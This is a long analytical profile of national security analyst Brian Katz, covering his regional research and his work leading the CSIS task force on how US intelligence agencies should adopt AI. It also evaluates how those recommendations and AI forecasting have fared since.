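# Brian Katz: from intelligence analyst to CSIS fellow and defense technology

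## From CIA analyst to CSIS fellow

Brian Katz is an American national security analyst who worked for the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the Pentagon before he became a fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. He was there from 2018 to 2021 and led research for a task force on how US intelligence agencies should use artificial intelligence and other new technology. He returned to the Pentagon in 2021, and by May 2026 he was working at the defense technology company Vannevar. His career is relevant to AI in intelligence because he wrote intelligence analysis for years and then took a policy job in which he had to read it.

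The agencies that produce this analysis form the Intelligence Community (IC), a coalition of 18 organizations that includes the CIA and the NSA, which specializes in intercepted communications. The Director of National Intelligence heads the coalition, oversees its budget and advises the president. The director's staff, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), is responsible for getting the agencies to work together, according to ODNI's *What We Do*. In July 2026, ODNI's acting director announced a 30 percent staff reduction (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote*). By November, the new director, Jay Clayton, was asking some of the dismissed employees to return, according to NBC News reporting in Political Wire's *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (2026).

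In *Intelligence and You* (2018), a guide for policymakers on the website War on the Rocks, Katz explained that officials receive both raw and finished intelligence. Raw intelligence is a single report, such as an intercepted conversation, an informant's account, or a satellite image of troops near a border. Finished intelligence is all-source analysis. An analyst reviews the raw reporting on a question, draws on years of knowledge of the subject, and writes a judgment, for instance on whether a partner's army can defeat an insurgency in the next two or three years and what that would mean for the United States.

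Open-source intelligence (OSINT) comes from public or commercially available information. In 2018 Katz doubted that public material could replace secret intelligence. He wrote that newspapers could keep an official up to date on the day's fighting or diplomacy, and that analysts read them too. But he considered published work "no substitute for real intelligence" on the plans and motives that adversaries hide.

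### Analyst and country director

Katz holds a bachelor's degree in economics from Duke University and a master's in international relations from the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies (SAIS). The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that gave him a fellowship for younger national security professionals in 2017, lists his early jobs as an analyst at CSIS, a Pentagon strategy office, the advisory firm Crumpton Group, and the energy investment bank Taylor DeJongh. He then became a military analyst in the US intelligence community, covering Eastern Europe and Russia, South Asia, and the Levant, the part of the Middle East that includes Syria and Lebanon. During several overseas tours, he advised senior US officers and diplomats.

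Military analysis is one of several career tracks for analysts, alongside political, economic, leadership, terrorism and cyber analysis. Katz wrote in *Policy and You* (2019), a companion guide for analysts, that a military analyst may cover the armed forces of a single country and spend two or three weeks on one paper about their performance in battle. He described the CIA's work as broad and strategic, with senior policymakers as its readers. By contrast, the National Academies' *A Decadal Survey of the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (2019) called much of the analyst's work "primarily tactical", meaning quick support for immediate decisions.

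In 2016 Katz moved from analysis to policy as country director for Syria in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the Pentagon's civilian leadership. A country director is a mid-level official who drafts options for more senior officials to debate, writes talking points, prepares superiors for meetings and sometimes attends in their place. Directors may have only days or hours for work that an analyst would have weeks to do, and may be responsible for military, political and economic policy toward several countries at once. Katz advised senior officials on the Syrian civil war and on the campaign against the Islamic State and al Qaeda. According to CNAS, he also represented his office at international talks on a cessation of hostilities in Syria and at planning conferences of the coalition against the Islamic State.

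Published biographies differ on how long Katz worked in intelligence. In 2017, CNAS wrote that he had spent six years in the intelligence community before his Pentagon post. His biography in CSIS's *Understanding the World of Encryption Users* (September 2020) lists a decade of government service at the CIA and the Department of Defense combined. CSIS now writes that he served "for a decade at the Central Intelligence Agency as a military analyst", and lists his jobs as team chief and Syria director in the same sentence. The decade could cover the CIA alone or include his time at the Pentagon.

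The Syria post probably explains part of the gap, though this is an inference. The Pentagon fills some of its policy jobs with staff on loan from other agencies, and in 2019 Katz urged analysts to try a "policy rotation" as a country director. If the CIA lent him to the Pentagon, 2016 and 2017 would count toward his years with the agency. That would raise the total only from six years to seven or eight. The rest of the gap may come from time back at the agency before he joined CSIS in 2018, his earlier Pentagon job, or loose rounding. The 2020 wording, which groups the two employers together, fits the 2017 account most easily.

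### A fellow on leave from government

Katz came to CSIS through the International Affairs Fellowship of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), which began in 1967 and has more than 600 alumni. CFR (2018) described such fellowships as a way to produce "scholar-practitioners", people who move between government and research. Think-tank fellows study policy questions and publish the results under their own names, for officials and the public. CSIS takes no positions as an institution, so the conclusions are the authors' own. For the first year Katz was still a government employee on leave, and he attached a disclaimer saying so to his articles.

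Katz wrote two guides for War on the Rocks about a failure he said he had seen from both sides. Analysts labor over papers that officials barely skim, and officials go into crisis meetings without having read their intelligence. He mostly blamed overload and each side's ignorance of the other. He told policymakers to read fewer raw reports, ask for the analysis they needed, and invite analysts to attack their plans. He told analysts to learn when and where officials would make a decision and to deliver their work before then, without softening a conclusion to please anyone. A later essayist in War on the Rocks called the guide for policymakers "clever" and wrote in the same spirit. Both guides draw on Katz's own experience and on conversations with former officials, so they are better evidence of how the job felt than of how common the problem was.

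### Iran and Hezbollah

Katz's regional writing covered the wars he had worked on in government. In CSIS's *Axis Rising* (2018), he examined the "axis of resistance", a partnership of Iran, the Syrian government and Hezbollah, the Lebanese party and armed group. The paper opens in December 2017, when the leader of an Iraqi militia stood in southern Lebanon, looked out over Israel and pledged to fight alongside Hezbollah.

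Katz argued that about five years of fighting, starting in 2013, had changed how these groups related to one another. Iran went into Syria, Iraq and Yemen mainly to rescue allies in danger. Once the fronts stabilized, it turned to offensive aims against Israel, Saudi Arabia and the United States. The militias meanwhile gained combat experience, learned to fight jointly, and came to see themselves as flanks of a single front. He concluded that the axis now worked more like an alliance under Iranian leadership than the usual picture of a patron and its proxies.

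He acknowledged large differences among the members. Hezbollah helped Iran devise strategy and set many of its own priorities. The Houthis, the rebels who held Yemen's capital, were allies but made their own decisions. The Afghan and Pakistani militias in Syria were full proxies, since Iran had recruited, armed and deployed them.

Katz argued that if the stronger militias had their own weapons, voters and followers, cutting off Iranian support would probably not be enough to weaken them. Pushing them back would likely take coercive diplomacy or force. Force was dangerous, though, because an attack on Hezbollah could bring in Iraqi militias or the Houthis, and Katz thought the axis was "probably" able to fight on several fronts at once. He also thought the axis could weaken if partners drifted away as they grew stronger, unrest turned Iran inward, or money ran short.

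He narrowed the question to one member, Hezbollah, in *Will Hezbollah's Rise Be Its Downfall?* CSIS records that the essay appeared in *Foreign Affairs* in March 2019, and it also ran in the magazine Majalla. Hezbollah had come out of the Syrian war with 20,000 to 30,000 active fighters and a near-veto over the Lebanese state. Katz wrote that it was arguably the most effective Arab army. It had also suffered thousands of casualties and was stretched thin. Israeli officials worried most about small GPS kits that could turn Hezbollah's crude rockets into accurate missiles.

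Katz saw a security dilemma between Hezbollah and Israel, in which steps one side took to protect itself made the other feel less safe. Hezbollah needed better weapons to deter Israel, but those weapons were also the most likely reason for Israel to strike. If that happened, Hezbollah would have to retaliate hard enough to deter another attack, but not so hard that it caused a war. Katz doubted that anyone could judge this reliably. In 2006, Hezbollah raided an Israeli patrol and set off a war that its leader, Hassan Nasrallah, later admitted he had not expected. Katz thought that in a new war the group could at best fight to a draw, with terrible losses for itself and Lebanon.

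The essay's warning was conditional and gave no date or odds, so it is hard to score, but its general direction held up well. By 2022 Byman, in *Hezbollah's Dilemmas*, found the group "more global" but weaker at home. Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023, and Israel and Hezbollah then fought a yearlong war. Hezbollah lost many of its leaders and much of its military infrastructure, signed a cease-fire in November 2024 and withdrew from southern Lebanon, according to *How Hezbollah Ends*, published on the website of Kataeb, a Lebanese political party. Soon afterward the Syrian government fell, which cut the supply route from Iran. Katz had called Syria the linchpin of the axis because of that route, but he had treated its government as saved.

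It is less clear whether he had the right mechanism. Ghaddar (2024), in *Hezbollah Post October 7*, blamed the defeat partly on Hezbollah being distracted elsewhere in the region while Israel had been preparing for this war since 2006. This is close to Katz's point that the group's own success had spread it thin. *Why Hezbollah Fell*, an article in a Georgetown University journal, attributes the fall mainly to ideological hubris and a lack of independence from Iran, which fits less well with Katz's emphasis on how much freedom Iran gave the group. The events that led to war also started with Hamas in Gaza, outside the spiral of missile factories and reprisals that he had described.

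Events have supported only some of the broader claims in *Axis Rising*. Katz was right that a war in one place could spread. Israel's campaign went from Gaza to Lebanon, Syria and Iran, as Rouhi recounted in *Iran’s Strategic Crossroads* (2025). But Rouhi also found that the fighting had tested the limits of the allies' commitments and coordination, which casts doubt on the idea of an alliance built on mutual defense. According to The Soufan Center's *The Diminished Strategic Value of Iran’s “Axis of Resistance”* (2025), the axis failed to deter Israeli and American attacks on Iran itself, and domestic politics held back Iran's partners. Katz had listed domestic politics as a constraint but seems to have given it too little weight.

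His claim that the militias were resilient has held up better. On balance, the individual groups survived much better than the alliance did. Chatham House's *The shape-shifting ‘axis of resistance’* (2025) attributes their staying power to local political strength and to networks that span the legal and illegal economy. Parchizadeh (2025), in *Iran’s Axis of Resistance after the 12-day war*, described outward calm and quiet rearmament after Israel's war with Iran that June. Century International's *The Axis of Resistance Returns to Its Local Roots* concluded that the groups could still cause disruption but could no longer deter their strongest enemies. A 2026 paper from Harvard's Belfer Center was more pessimistic about Iran's prospects and found "structural degradation" of the whole model.

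### Militias and mercenaries

The United States and its allies wanted to defeat the Islamic State without sending large armies, so they also trained, supported and relied on local fighters. In *Imperfect Proxies*, Katz (2019) asked what happens when these governments have no local government they can work with. He compared Mali, where the state was weak, Libya, where it was divided, and Syria, where it was hostile, and judged the militias in each case by their motivation and capability.

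In every case, he found that the militias fought hard, knew the ground, and took territory quickly, but were much worse at holding it. In Libya, fighters from the city of Misrata, with Western advisers and airstrikes, cleared the Islamic State from Sirte in 2016. The coalition fell apart soon after the victory, and Sirte's tribes suspected a Misratan takeover. In Mali, France's mostly Tuareg partners attacked Fulani communities, which helped the local Islamic State branch pose as the Fulani's defender.

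Syria was the case Katz knew best. The Kurdish militia there, the YPG, became the main infantry force against the Islamic State, but in 2016 it also helped the Syrian government encircle Aleppo, which hurt the opposition Washington was supporting. Katz still thought governments could reasonably choose militias as partners when a threat was urgent. He wanted those governments to pair the military campaign with a political plan and to expect to keep some advisers and aircraft in place afterward.

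Katz did not test how militias compare with weak national armies, and his three cases cannot show it. But the choice he described still arises. According to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Burden Sharing with Non-Traditional Counterterrorism Partners*, militias are still sometimes the only force available, and in Afghanistan and Syria the possible partner may now be a government of current or former terrorists.

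Katz also researched Russia's private military companies, such as the Wagner Group, which fight abroad in cooperation with the Russian state. For *Moscow's Mercenary Wars*, a visual report, he and three CSIS colleagues traced suspected or proven operations in as many as 30 countries. *Russia's Corporate Soldiers*, a longer study that Katz co-wrote with Jones, Doxsee and others, followed in July 2021. It pointed to the companies' operational failures and human rights abuses, and argued that the United States and its partners could exploit these weaknesses and should coordinate their response more closely.

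### The encryption report

Katz's work on technology at CSIS included the September 2020 report on encryption users, which he wrote with Lindsey Sheppard, Collett Preston and Kathleen Hicks. It dealt with an old problem for police and intelligence services, which was how to get access to encrypted data. With "recoverable" encryption, the company that provides a service can unlock a customer's data if it has to, while with "unrecoverable" encryption only the user holds the key. Both major phone operating systems and a growing number of messaging apps had moved to unrecoverable encryption, so a democracy that promised its citizens privacy might be unable to read a suspect's messages.

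The team approached this through five communities of encryption users with competing needs: independent voices such as journalists, at-risk groups, businesses and organizations, people in foreign policy, and terrorists and other extremists. *The Spectrum of Encryption*, a related study by Sheppard, Katz and colleagues, used the same five. The team then considered what each group wanted from encryption, such as group chats or payments, and how its situation varied by country. For example, a journalist under an autocracy may depend on the same encrypted channel that an extremist uses to hide in a country with strong privacy laws.

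CSIS's one firm conclusion from this was that constitutional principles and civil liberties made it "untenable" for democracies to require companies to build products that the state can read, as autocracies often do. It cited Australia and Germany as countries that sought suspects' data within legal limits, and it wanted the United States to work toward international standards because a patchwork of national rules affects anyone who communicates across borders. Beyond that, it recommended a "nuanced approach", which does not settle what police with a warrant should do when only the suspect can unlock the phone.

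CSIS disclosed that Facebook had supported the research with a financial gift. Facebook owned WhatsApp, a messaging service with unrecoverable encryption, and had a direct stake in whether governments could order companies to build in access. The conclusion against design mandates was the one that suited Facebook best, though many people with no such stake also oppose mandates.

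## Leading research for the Technology and Intelligence Task Force

Katz's main work on AI at CSIS was a year-long study of how the intelligence community should use it. CSIS (2020) announced the Technology and Intelligence Task Force on March 5, 2020, and promised an "action plan" for government and industry. Katz led the research and published three briefs that year, in April, July and October, all more than two years before ChatGPT was released.

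### Members and titles

Katz was the task force's research director. Avril Haines, a former deputy director of the CIA, and Stephanie O'Sullivan, a former second-ranking official at ODNI, co-chaired it. Haines left at the end of July 2020, and that November President-elect Joe Biden picked her as the next Director of National Intelligence, according to CNAS (2020). Kathleen Hicks, who headed CSIS's International Security Program and worked with Katz on the encryption report, was senior adviser. She and Katz left the task force in January 2021, according to CSIS.

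*Brian Katz*, his later CSIS biography, gives his title as "executive director" and credits him with "authoring" the final report. He appears as research director in the task force's own documents from the launch to the end, and the report came out under the group's name. The two titles probably describe the same job.

Most of the twelve commissioners were former senior officials, and none came from a civil liberties organization. The former officials included John McLaughlin, once acting director of the CIA; Rick Ledgett, a former deputy director of the NSA; Robert Cardillo, who had led the agency that analyzes satellite imagery; and Jason Matheny, who had run the intelligence community's advanced research agency. Another commissioner, Amy Zegart, researched intelligence at Stanford.

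### Method and sponsors

CSIS's final report, *Maintaining the Intelligence Edge* (2021), describes a twelve-month project with three research phases of three months each, covering the collection of information, its analysis, and the distribution of finished intelligence. In each phase, staff reviewed the literature and interviewed officials, technologists and congressional aides, with dozens of interviews and briefings over the year. Each phase also included a formal task force meeting where commissioners and outside experts heard and commented on the initial findings. The study focused on AI, cloud computing, sensors and data analytics, and on strategic intelligence for senior policymakers.

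Interviews with intelligence veterans and technology suppliers were a reasonable way to learn what experienced people thought was possible, but the research included no trials measuring whether a tool improved analysts' work. In April, Katz had published a working hypothesis that technology could transform intelligence work if people and organizations changed too, and that the expertise of intelligence community professionals would remain a distinct American advantage. The final report repeats both ideas almost unchanged. The interviews were unlikely to overturn either one.

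Four companies paid for the work: Booz Allen Hamilton, a large government contractor; Rebellion Defense, a defense software start-up; Redhorse, a technology contractor; and Thomson Reuters Special Services, which sells data and analysis to government. More than a dozen technology firms, including Palantir, Anduril, Google and Microsoft, briefed the task force. Companies like these stood to gain if the agencies bought more commercial technology, and the final report urged the agencies to do so quickly.

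That does not show that the sponsors shaped the findings. ODNI already had its own program for bringing AI into intelligence work, and the briefs include criticism that vendors would not have wanted. Katz wrote that suppliers were opaque about their algorithms and that analysts were "overwhelmed" by new tools of little use to them. The money may have had more influence on the choice of question. The study focused on how to overcome the obstacles to adopting technology, which leaves less room for asking whether a given task needs AI at all. But the same former officials might have chosen the same question with public funding.

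### The first two briefs

Katz opened the series in April with CSIS's *The Intelligence Edge*, which gave an initial list of uses for AI at every stage of intelligence work. Software would label satellite images, transcribe and translate intercepted calls, and search public data for potential informants. It would help analysts find relevant reports, write routine summaries and check their judgments against other data. It would also help choose each official's daily reading.

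His reasons concerned competition as much as efficiency. The IC took years to buy technology that went out of date in months, while China could steer civilian research toward its intelligence services. Private companies, with commercial satellites and better data tools, could soon analyze world events at a fraction of the IC's cost. Katz called this last challenge "even existential" for the agencies. He thought, as he had in 2018, that learning an adversary's hidden plans could require secret intelligence, but he now expected outsiders to match the IC's analysis of current events.

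CSIS's *The Collection Edge* followed in July. It started from the premise that the agencies already gathered far more than they could process and that their priorities kept shifting, most recently toward the Covid-19 pandemic. Katz proposed that officials set priorities centrally while software scheduled the satellites and sensors and picked the right one for each target, learning from earlier choices. Image recognition would advance from spotting a tank to identifying its model and, with other data, its recent movements. Other programs would summarize intercepted conversations, map the links between people and organizations, and extract names and phone numbers from captured devices. For human intelligence, software would build a "digital pattern of life" of a possible agent to predict the person's movements and check whether they had access to secrets.

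Much of the July brief covers how China and Russia could use the same tools. Cameras and biometric checks would make it harder for an American officer to keep a false identity. An adversary could plant false data in a training set to make an image classifier misidentify a friend as an enemy, or flood analysts with fake imagery and reports. Katz also listed problems inside the agencies, such as data systems that could not exchange files and teams that gave data scientists second-tier roles.

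He also warned that the IC could not assume leading American technology firms would support its work. Six years later, this became a practical problem when Anthropic declined to lift restrictions on using its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The defense secretary then labeled its products a supply chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase them out, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Anthropic brought a legal challenge against the move.

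### Analysis and distribution

The October brief, CSIS's *The Analytic Edge*, was the closest to Katz's old job as an intelligence analyst. It opens with an analyst in 2030 looking back with pity on analysts in 2020, who juggled several queues of reports, hand-kept spreadsheets and map files full of errors, with no way to combine them. Katz wanted AI to give analysts "strategic bandwidth", meaning time to think.

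Software would rank incoming reports, summarize the long ones, and tag each with its time, place and people. It would learn what normal activity looked like in a country and flag small changes that might add up to a surprise. It would also draft the daily updates on foreign conflicts, which Katz said were often just summaries of news reports. Because the IC's forecasting record was mixed, he thought advanced open-source tools could "supplement or even substitute for" its analysts in that work.

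Katz also wanted AI to challenge analysts' arguments as they built them. Software would look for reports that contradicted an argument, check how accurate similar judgments had been, and suggest other hypotheses. This was meant to counter confirmation bias, the habit of favoring evidence for what one already believes. Yet the same brief proposes a queue that learns each analyst's tastes and recommends similar material, as a shopping site does, which could easily strengthen the bias. The final report's partial fix is to set up some systems to look for reports outside the analyst's usual sources.

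The task force published no separate brief on distribution, so its findings on the subject are in *Maintaining the Intelligence Edge*. The report describes software that would answer an official's question by searching existing papers and condensing them into a draft. The software would also assemble reading to suit the official's meetings and travel, and record which articles the official opened. The task force recognized that officials could use such a system to read only what supported their policies, and it wanted analysts to keep control of the content. One intelligence official also pointed out that the IC has very few customers, perhaps too few to train a system on their habits.

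Katz acknowledged the limits in October. Many AI systems need labeled data to learn, and only staff with security clearances could label secret data. Good analysis also relies partly on intuition that nobody has written down, so it is hard to model. Analysts could not use a program's conclusion unless they could find out how the program had reached it. But Katz thought the greatest barrier might be the analysts themselves, who trusted their familiar methods. Their managers changed jobs every two or three years and had little reason to risk a long project that might fail.

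### One question, from request to answer

To see how these pieces would fit together, suppose a White House official asks whether protests in a country will turn into civil war.

Before anyone redirects a satellite or an informant, software searches the agencies' existing records and public sources. It finds 4,000 items from the past two weeks and moves 60 to the top of the analyst's queue because they mention deaths, troop movements or the president's inner circle. It then translates the local posts, removes duplicates and drafts a one-page summary. According to the summary, protests have spread from two cities to nine, and an army brigade has left its barracks. The analyst checks the page against the original reports and corrects a date.

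The analyst at first expects the army to stay loyal and the protests to fade. When asked for evidence against this, the software returns two reports that the brigade's soldiers have gone three months without pay. It also finds an old paper in which the agency overestimated this army's loyalty, and it suggests that the brigade might change sides.

The analyst then has to decide what the missing pay means. The brigade's commander comes from the president's home region and stood by him in an earlier crisis, and one of the two reports comes from a source with a grudge. The analyst judges with moderate confidence that civil war is unlikely, and writes that a split in the army would be the main warning sign. In the paper, the analyst also tells the official which parts of the work the software did.

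### "What" for machines, "why" for people

This workflow is based on a division of labor that Katz set out at the end of *The Analytic Edge*. He split a policymaker's question into five parts: what is happening, why, what impact it has, where it is heading, and what it means for the United States. AI would be most useful for the "what" and could help measure impact. Explaining motives and drawing out the implications for policy were mainly jobs for human experts. Forecasting fell in between, since Katz expected AI to get better at projecting events as it advanced.

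He argued that sensors and databases can capture the traces events leave, but that understanding a leader's motives takes knowledge of history, context and personalities. He also argued that if private firms could soon report the "what" faster and more cheaply, the IC would gain little from being a slightly better "classified CNN". It could compete better by combining secret sources with experienced analysts to explain the "why".

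Questions about what is happening can't always be separated from questions about intentions. Whether trucks at a border are part of an exercise or the start of an invasion, for example, depends on what someone intends. Katz also suggested that software could help assess motives and influence by inferring who mattered in a foreign leader's circle and helping predict how the leader would respond to different US policies.

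### How the division has held up

By 2026 the CIA was using AI in much the way Katz had described. Its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in April that the agency had run more than 300 AI projects the year before and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) described the report as written without human involvement. Neither Semafor nor Defense One gave the report's subject or any measure of its quality, so it is better evidence that the CIA was willing to use AI this way than that the AI did the job well.

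Ellis also promised AI "coworkers" that "won't do the thinking for our analysts" but will help draft key judgments, the main conclusions of an intelligence paper. Katz had reserved that kind of work for people, apart from routine updates, and it is hard to see how drafting a conclusion can be separated from thinking about it.

Research on open-source intelligence supports Katz on drafting but shows a gap in reliability. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of the field, found that language models can write reports in the right format, and one system cited its sources with 96 percent accuracy. But no study in the survey showed a system that fully met the standard for verified intelligence, which requires a traceable source for every claim, well-calibrated confidence levels, open treatment of disagreements between sources, and a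 human check for errors and deception.

One evaluation in the survey tested models on sorting, searching and report writing. They could produce structured drafts in the first two stages, but none wrote an acceptable report on complex cases of who was behind a cyber threat. That is a factual question, which falls on the machine's side of Katz's line. The models seem to have struggled with difficult, contested evidence, which turns up on both sides of the line. Published studies lag behind the newest models, so current systems may do better.

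Forecasting has changed the most. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. It uses the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event an 80 percent chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it does not. In an earlier update from the institute, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, superforecasters led by 0.017 points, and the trend pointed to parity around November 2026.

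Parity seems to have arrived sooner. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the median superforecaster forecast on questions taken from prediction platforms. "Indistinguishable" means that the data cannot rule out equal accuracy, which is weaker than showing it. The institute also had to extrapolate from superforecaster predictions it last collected in 2024.

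In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the result, criticized the comparison. It objected that the humans in 2024 had mostly worked alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although teams do better. It also suspected that some systems relied on market prices. In an earlier test, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had been given. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, professionals still beat bots in the *FutureEval spring results*, and *AI forecasting in 2026* ranked bots ahead of the public but behind the best forecasters.

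Even on the less generous reading, AI is now close to the best human forecasters on public questions. Katz's guess that machines might replace analysts in some forecasting was a good one, and this has become likelier sooner than his cautious wording suggested. It is uncertain how far these results carry over to secret intelligence, because ForecastBench questions have clear outcomes and plenty of public data, while an agency may be asking about a plan known to five people. Officials also need explanations as well as probabilities. An official who hears that civil war is 30 percent likely still needs to know whether paying the soldiers would help.

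There is less evidence on the "why" itself. *Before the Action* (2026) tests how well 15 language models generate hypotheses across 988 cases. In one version, the models can use 12 techniques from intelligence analysis, such as listing rival explanations and checking each against the evidence. This is close to the critic's role Katz had in mind. But another language model judges the answers, so a hypothesis can score highly by being persuasive to that model even if it is wrong.

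Pfaff (2026) poses the most serious challenge to Katz's division in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, an essay in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*. Pfaff, a researcher at the National Intelligence University, argues that generative AI affects how analysts frame a problem before they reach any conclusion, which makes it a "co-author of analytic reasoning". Analysts may give too much weight to fluent text, especially when they are short of time, and junior analysts may lose the exchanges with mentors that teach them judgment. The essay includes no experiment to test these arguments. Its claim that AI cannot think is also weakly supported, since it relies partly on a language model's answers about itself.

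The point about framing is stronger, and it holds no matter how capable the models become. In the invented example, the analyst could weigh the soldiers' missing pay only because the software had found the two reports. If it had ranked them too low and then missed them again when searching for contrary evidence, the analyst would have explained the wrong set of facts. Katz's main safeguard was for analysts to tell policymakers how they had used AI and how much it had influenced a judgment. Pfaff wants more, including a record of the prompts, the use of several models on the same problem, and reviews that trace mistaken judgments back to the AI's part in them.

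## The task force's final report and what followed

CSIS presented the task force's final report, *Maintaining the Intelligence Edge*, on January 14, 2021, six days before Joe Biden became president. Its main recommendations were for the incoming Director of National Intelligence. The report presents the views of the task force as a group, so its conclusions are not necessarily Katz's own.

The task force wrote that the intelligence community was entering 2021 "flatly behind the technology curve". It argued that agencies could already buy technology that would improve every stage of their work, but that they were held back mainly by a culture that avoided risk and preferred familiar methods. It warned that if they did not change, they would lose their advantage over China and Russia, and policymakers would turn to other sources.

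The warning about China and Russia mostly concerned their plans and organization, including China's ability to steer civilian research toward its intelligence services. The task force gave little evidence of how well either country's spies were already using AI, though such evidence may be secret.

The warning about policymakers was more concrete, and followed Katz's April point about competition from private firms. An agency that waited for a secret source might deliver a better paper, but only after the decision had been made. Hacks and leaks would also make secrets lose their value sooner. But a policymaker who gets a sound assessment from a private firm is no worse informed, so this part of the argument concerns the agencies' standing more than the country's safety, except where the question requires secret intelligence.

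### Was culture the main obstacle?

The task force based its claim about culture mainly on interviews with unnamed officials, experts and companies. It heard several times that "the IC does not have a technology problem; it has a culture problem". One expert described a "romanticism" about traditional fieldwork among officers who recruit spies. A software firm said it had waited ten months between being awarded a contract and being on contract. Another said two and a half years had passed between an agency's requirements and the first delivery.

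Officials and engineers made similar complaints, which makes those complaints somewhat more credible, but the task force did not report how many people agreed or what any dissenters thought. The technology firms also had a reason to blame their customers' caution rather than their own products.

Culture is also hard to separate from other causes, several of which the task force itself described. Agencies lacked labeled data, their networks did not connect, and their budget and purchasing cycles were too slow for software. Some tools also saved analysts too little time to justify learning them, so it was sensible to ignore them, and a bolder culture would not have made them more useful.

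Some of the task force's own examples show agencies changing quickly. They adopted shared cloud computing before much of the federal government did and found ways to work remotely during the Covid-19 pandemic. The task force cited the CIA's Directorate of Operations, which runs the agency's spies, as a model for taking risks sensibly, although it had also called spy recruiters resistant to change.

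Culture probably slowed adoption, but the interviews cannot establish that it was the primary obstacle. Comparing teams that had the same tools and rules but different managers would provide stronger evidence. The task force came close to proposing this when it urged leaders to study the units that had embraced new technology. Nearly five years later, the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) included a section on improving the IC's measures of technology adoption.

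### The main recommendations

The task force made 103 recommendations. Many are for studies, pilot projects, training courses or conferences, and almost none includes a deadline or a cost estimate.

The task force's top proposal was an Intelligence Innovation Initiative, which the new director would announce and the director's principal deputy would run. It would include many of the other proposals, such as faster software purchasing and training for the contracting officers who decide what agencies can buy. The task force also wanted agencies to give users early versions of software and improve them with feedback, instead of waiting for a finished product.

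The task force proposed an Intelligence Innovation Board that would bring agency officials together every quarter with people from technology companies, research institutions and venture capital. It reasoned that most useful AI now came from the private sector, so agencies could no longer expect to invent it themselves. They had to become "fast followers", learning early what companies were building and telling those companies what intelligence officers needed.

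The task force proposed a Technology Investment Fund, run by ODNI, for needs that would never attract commercial investment. The fund would pay for AI built for secret work and for longer-term research in fields such as biotechnology and quantum computing. The money would be available over several years, so projects would not depend on each annual budget. The task force did not suggest a size for the fund.

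The task force also wanted agencies to collect and analyze much more intelligence on foreign technology. It believed they had given science a lower priority than foreign leaders, armies and economies. It asked the main collection agencies to aim to double the number of positions for this work by 2023, and it wanted science specialists on the teams that follow individual countries. ODNI would produce a yearly "net assessment", which compares the two sides of a competition and considers how each might respond to the other. A net assessment of quantum sensors, for example, would cover how good China's sensors were likely to become, what the United States could do about them, and how China might react.

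A less prominent proposal would have tested some of the task force's claims. Agencies would hold forecasting tournaments between people, AI models and combinations of the two. One team would use only open sources and compete against forecasts based mainly on secret intelligence. The results could show how much secret intelligence and AI each added to accuracy, at least on questions with clear outcomes.

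### Where to put open-source intelligence

The task force thought open-source intelligence should have the same standing as intercepted communications, satellite imagery and human spies. The intelligence community's Open Source Center was then part of the CIA's technology directorate, and every commissioner thought this was the wrong place for it. They wanted the center to serve all the agencies, write unclassified analysis for diplomats, companies and the public, and test new AI tools away from classified networks. It could also employ recruits waiting for security clearances.

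They considered three new homes for the center:

- **An independent agency.** It would stay close to the daily work of intelligence and could do most or all of the jobs the commissioners had in mind. But the government would have to build it almost from scratch, and it might still struggle in a community that preferred secret information.
- **The State Department.** Diplomats already rely heavily on unclassified information, and the center could work more easily with companies and researchers. But it might have little influence on the other agencies' analysis, and the IC could lose much of the benefit of AI and OSINT.
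- **ODNI.** The center could serve every agency without answering to any single one, and ODNI already handled innovation and public outreach. But ODNI's job is to coordinate the agencies, and this would have it running a large operation of its own.

The commissioners could not agree. The choice depends on whether OSINT would benefit more from being close to secret work or from being away from the people who undervalue it. The task force had argued strongly for both. Its criticism of agency culture supports putting the center in the State Department, while its insistence that analysts combine public and secret information supports keeping it inside the IC.

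The report recommended a separate study of the question and, in the meantime, an OSINT lead at ODNI. It also recommended opening unclassified offices near technology centers, starting in the San Francisco Bay Area.

### The risks of using AI and of waiting

The task force described several ways AI could fail. Systems can be brittle, meaning that a small change in conditions makes them perform badly in unexpected ways. For example, an image classifier trained to recognize a vehicle in desert photographs might miss it in snow. Many advanced systems are also opaque, so nobody can fully trace how they reached a conclusion. Bias can enter when people define a problem, choose the data or label it.

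Adversaries can make these problems worse by hacking a system or, as Katz had warned in July, by planting false data in its training set. The task force added that analysts may stop using a system if adversaries convince them it is compromised, even if it isn't.

To find such weaknesses, the task force proposed a national center for red-teaming, in which specialists attack a system as an enemy would. The center would be independent and employ country experts as well as engineers to make the attacks realistic. Agencies would also test systems before use and monitor them afterward, because performance can drift. For these proposals, the task force cited an October 2020 paper on testing military AI that its former co-chair, Haines, had co-written.

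For opaque systems, the task force wanted common standards on how to explain AI's part in an analysis and when not to use certain kinds of algorithm. It also suggested model cards, short documents that describe what a model is for and how well it performs. Analysts and data scientists would have to stay involved, especially in critical decisions, until users had good grounds for confidence in the model. This kind of human review would therefore be temporary, and monitoring would have to catch any later problems.

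The task force gave privacy less attention. Large collections of public data often include information about Americans, and the task force thought the existing rules suited narrow searches better than broad ones. It asked ODNI's civil liberties office to find ways for agencies to use the data while respecting individual rights, and to identify rules that needed updating. The task force assumed that agencies should have the data, whereas a civil liberties group might have started by asking which data they should not collect or buy.

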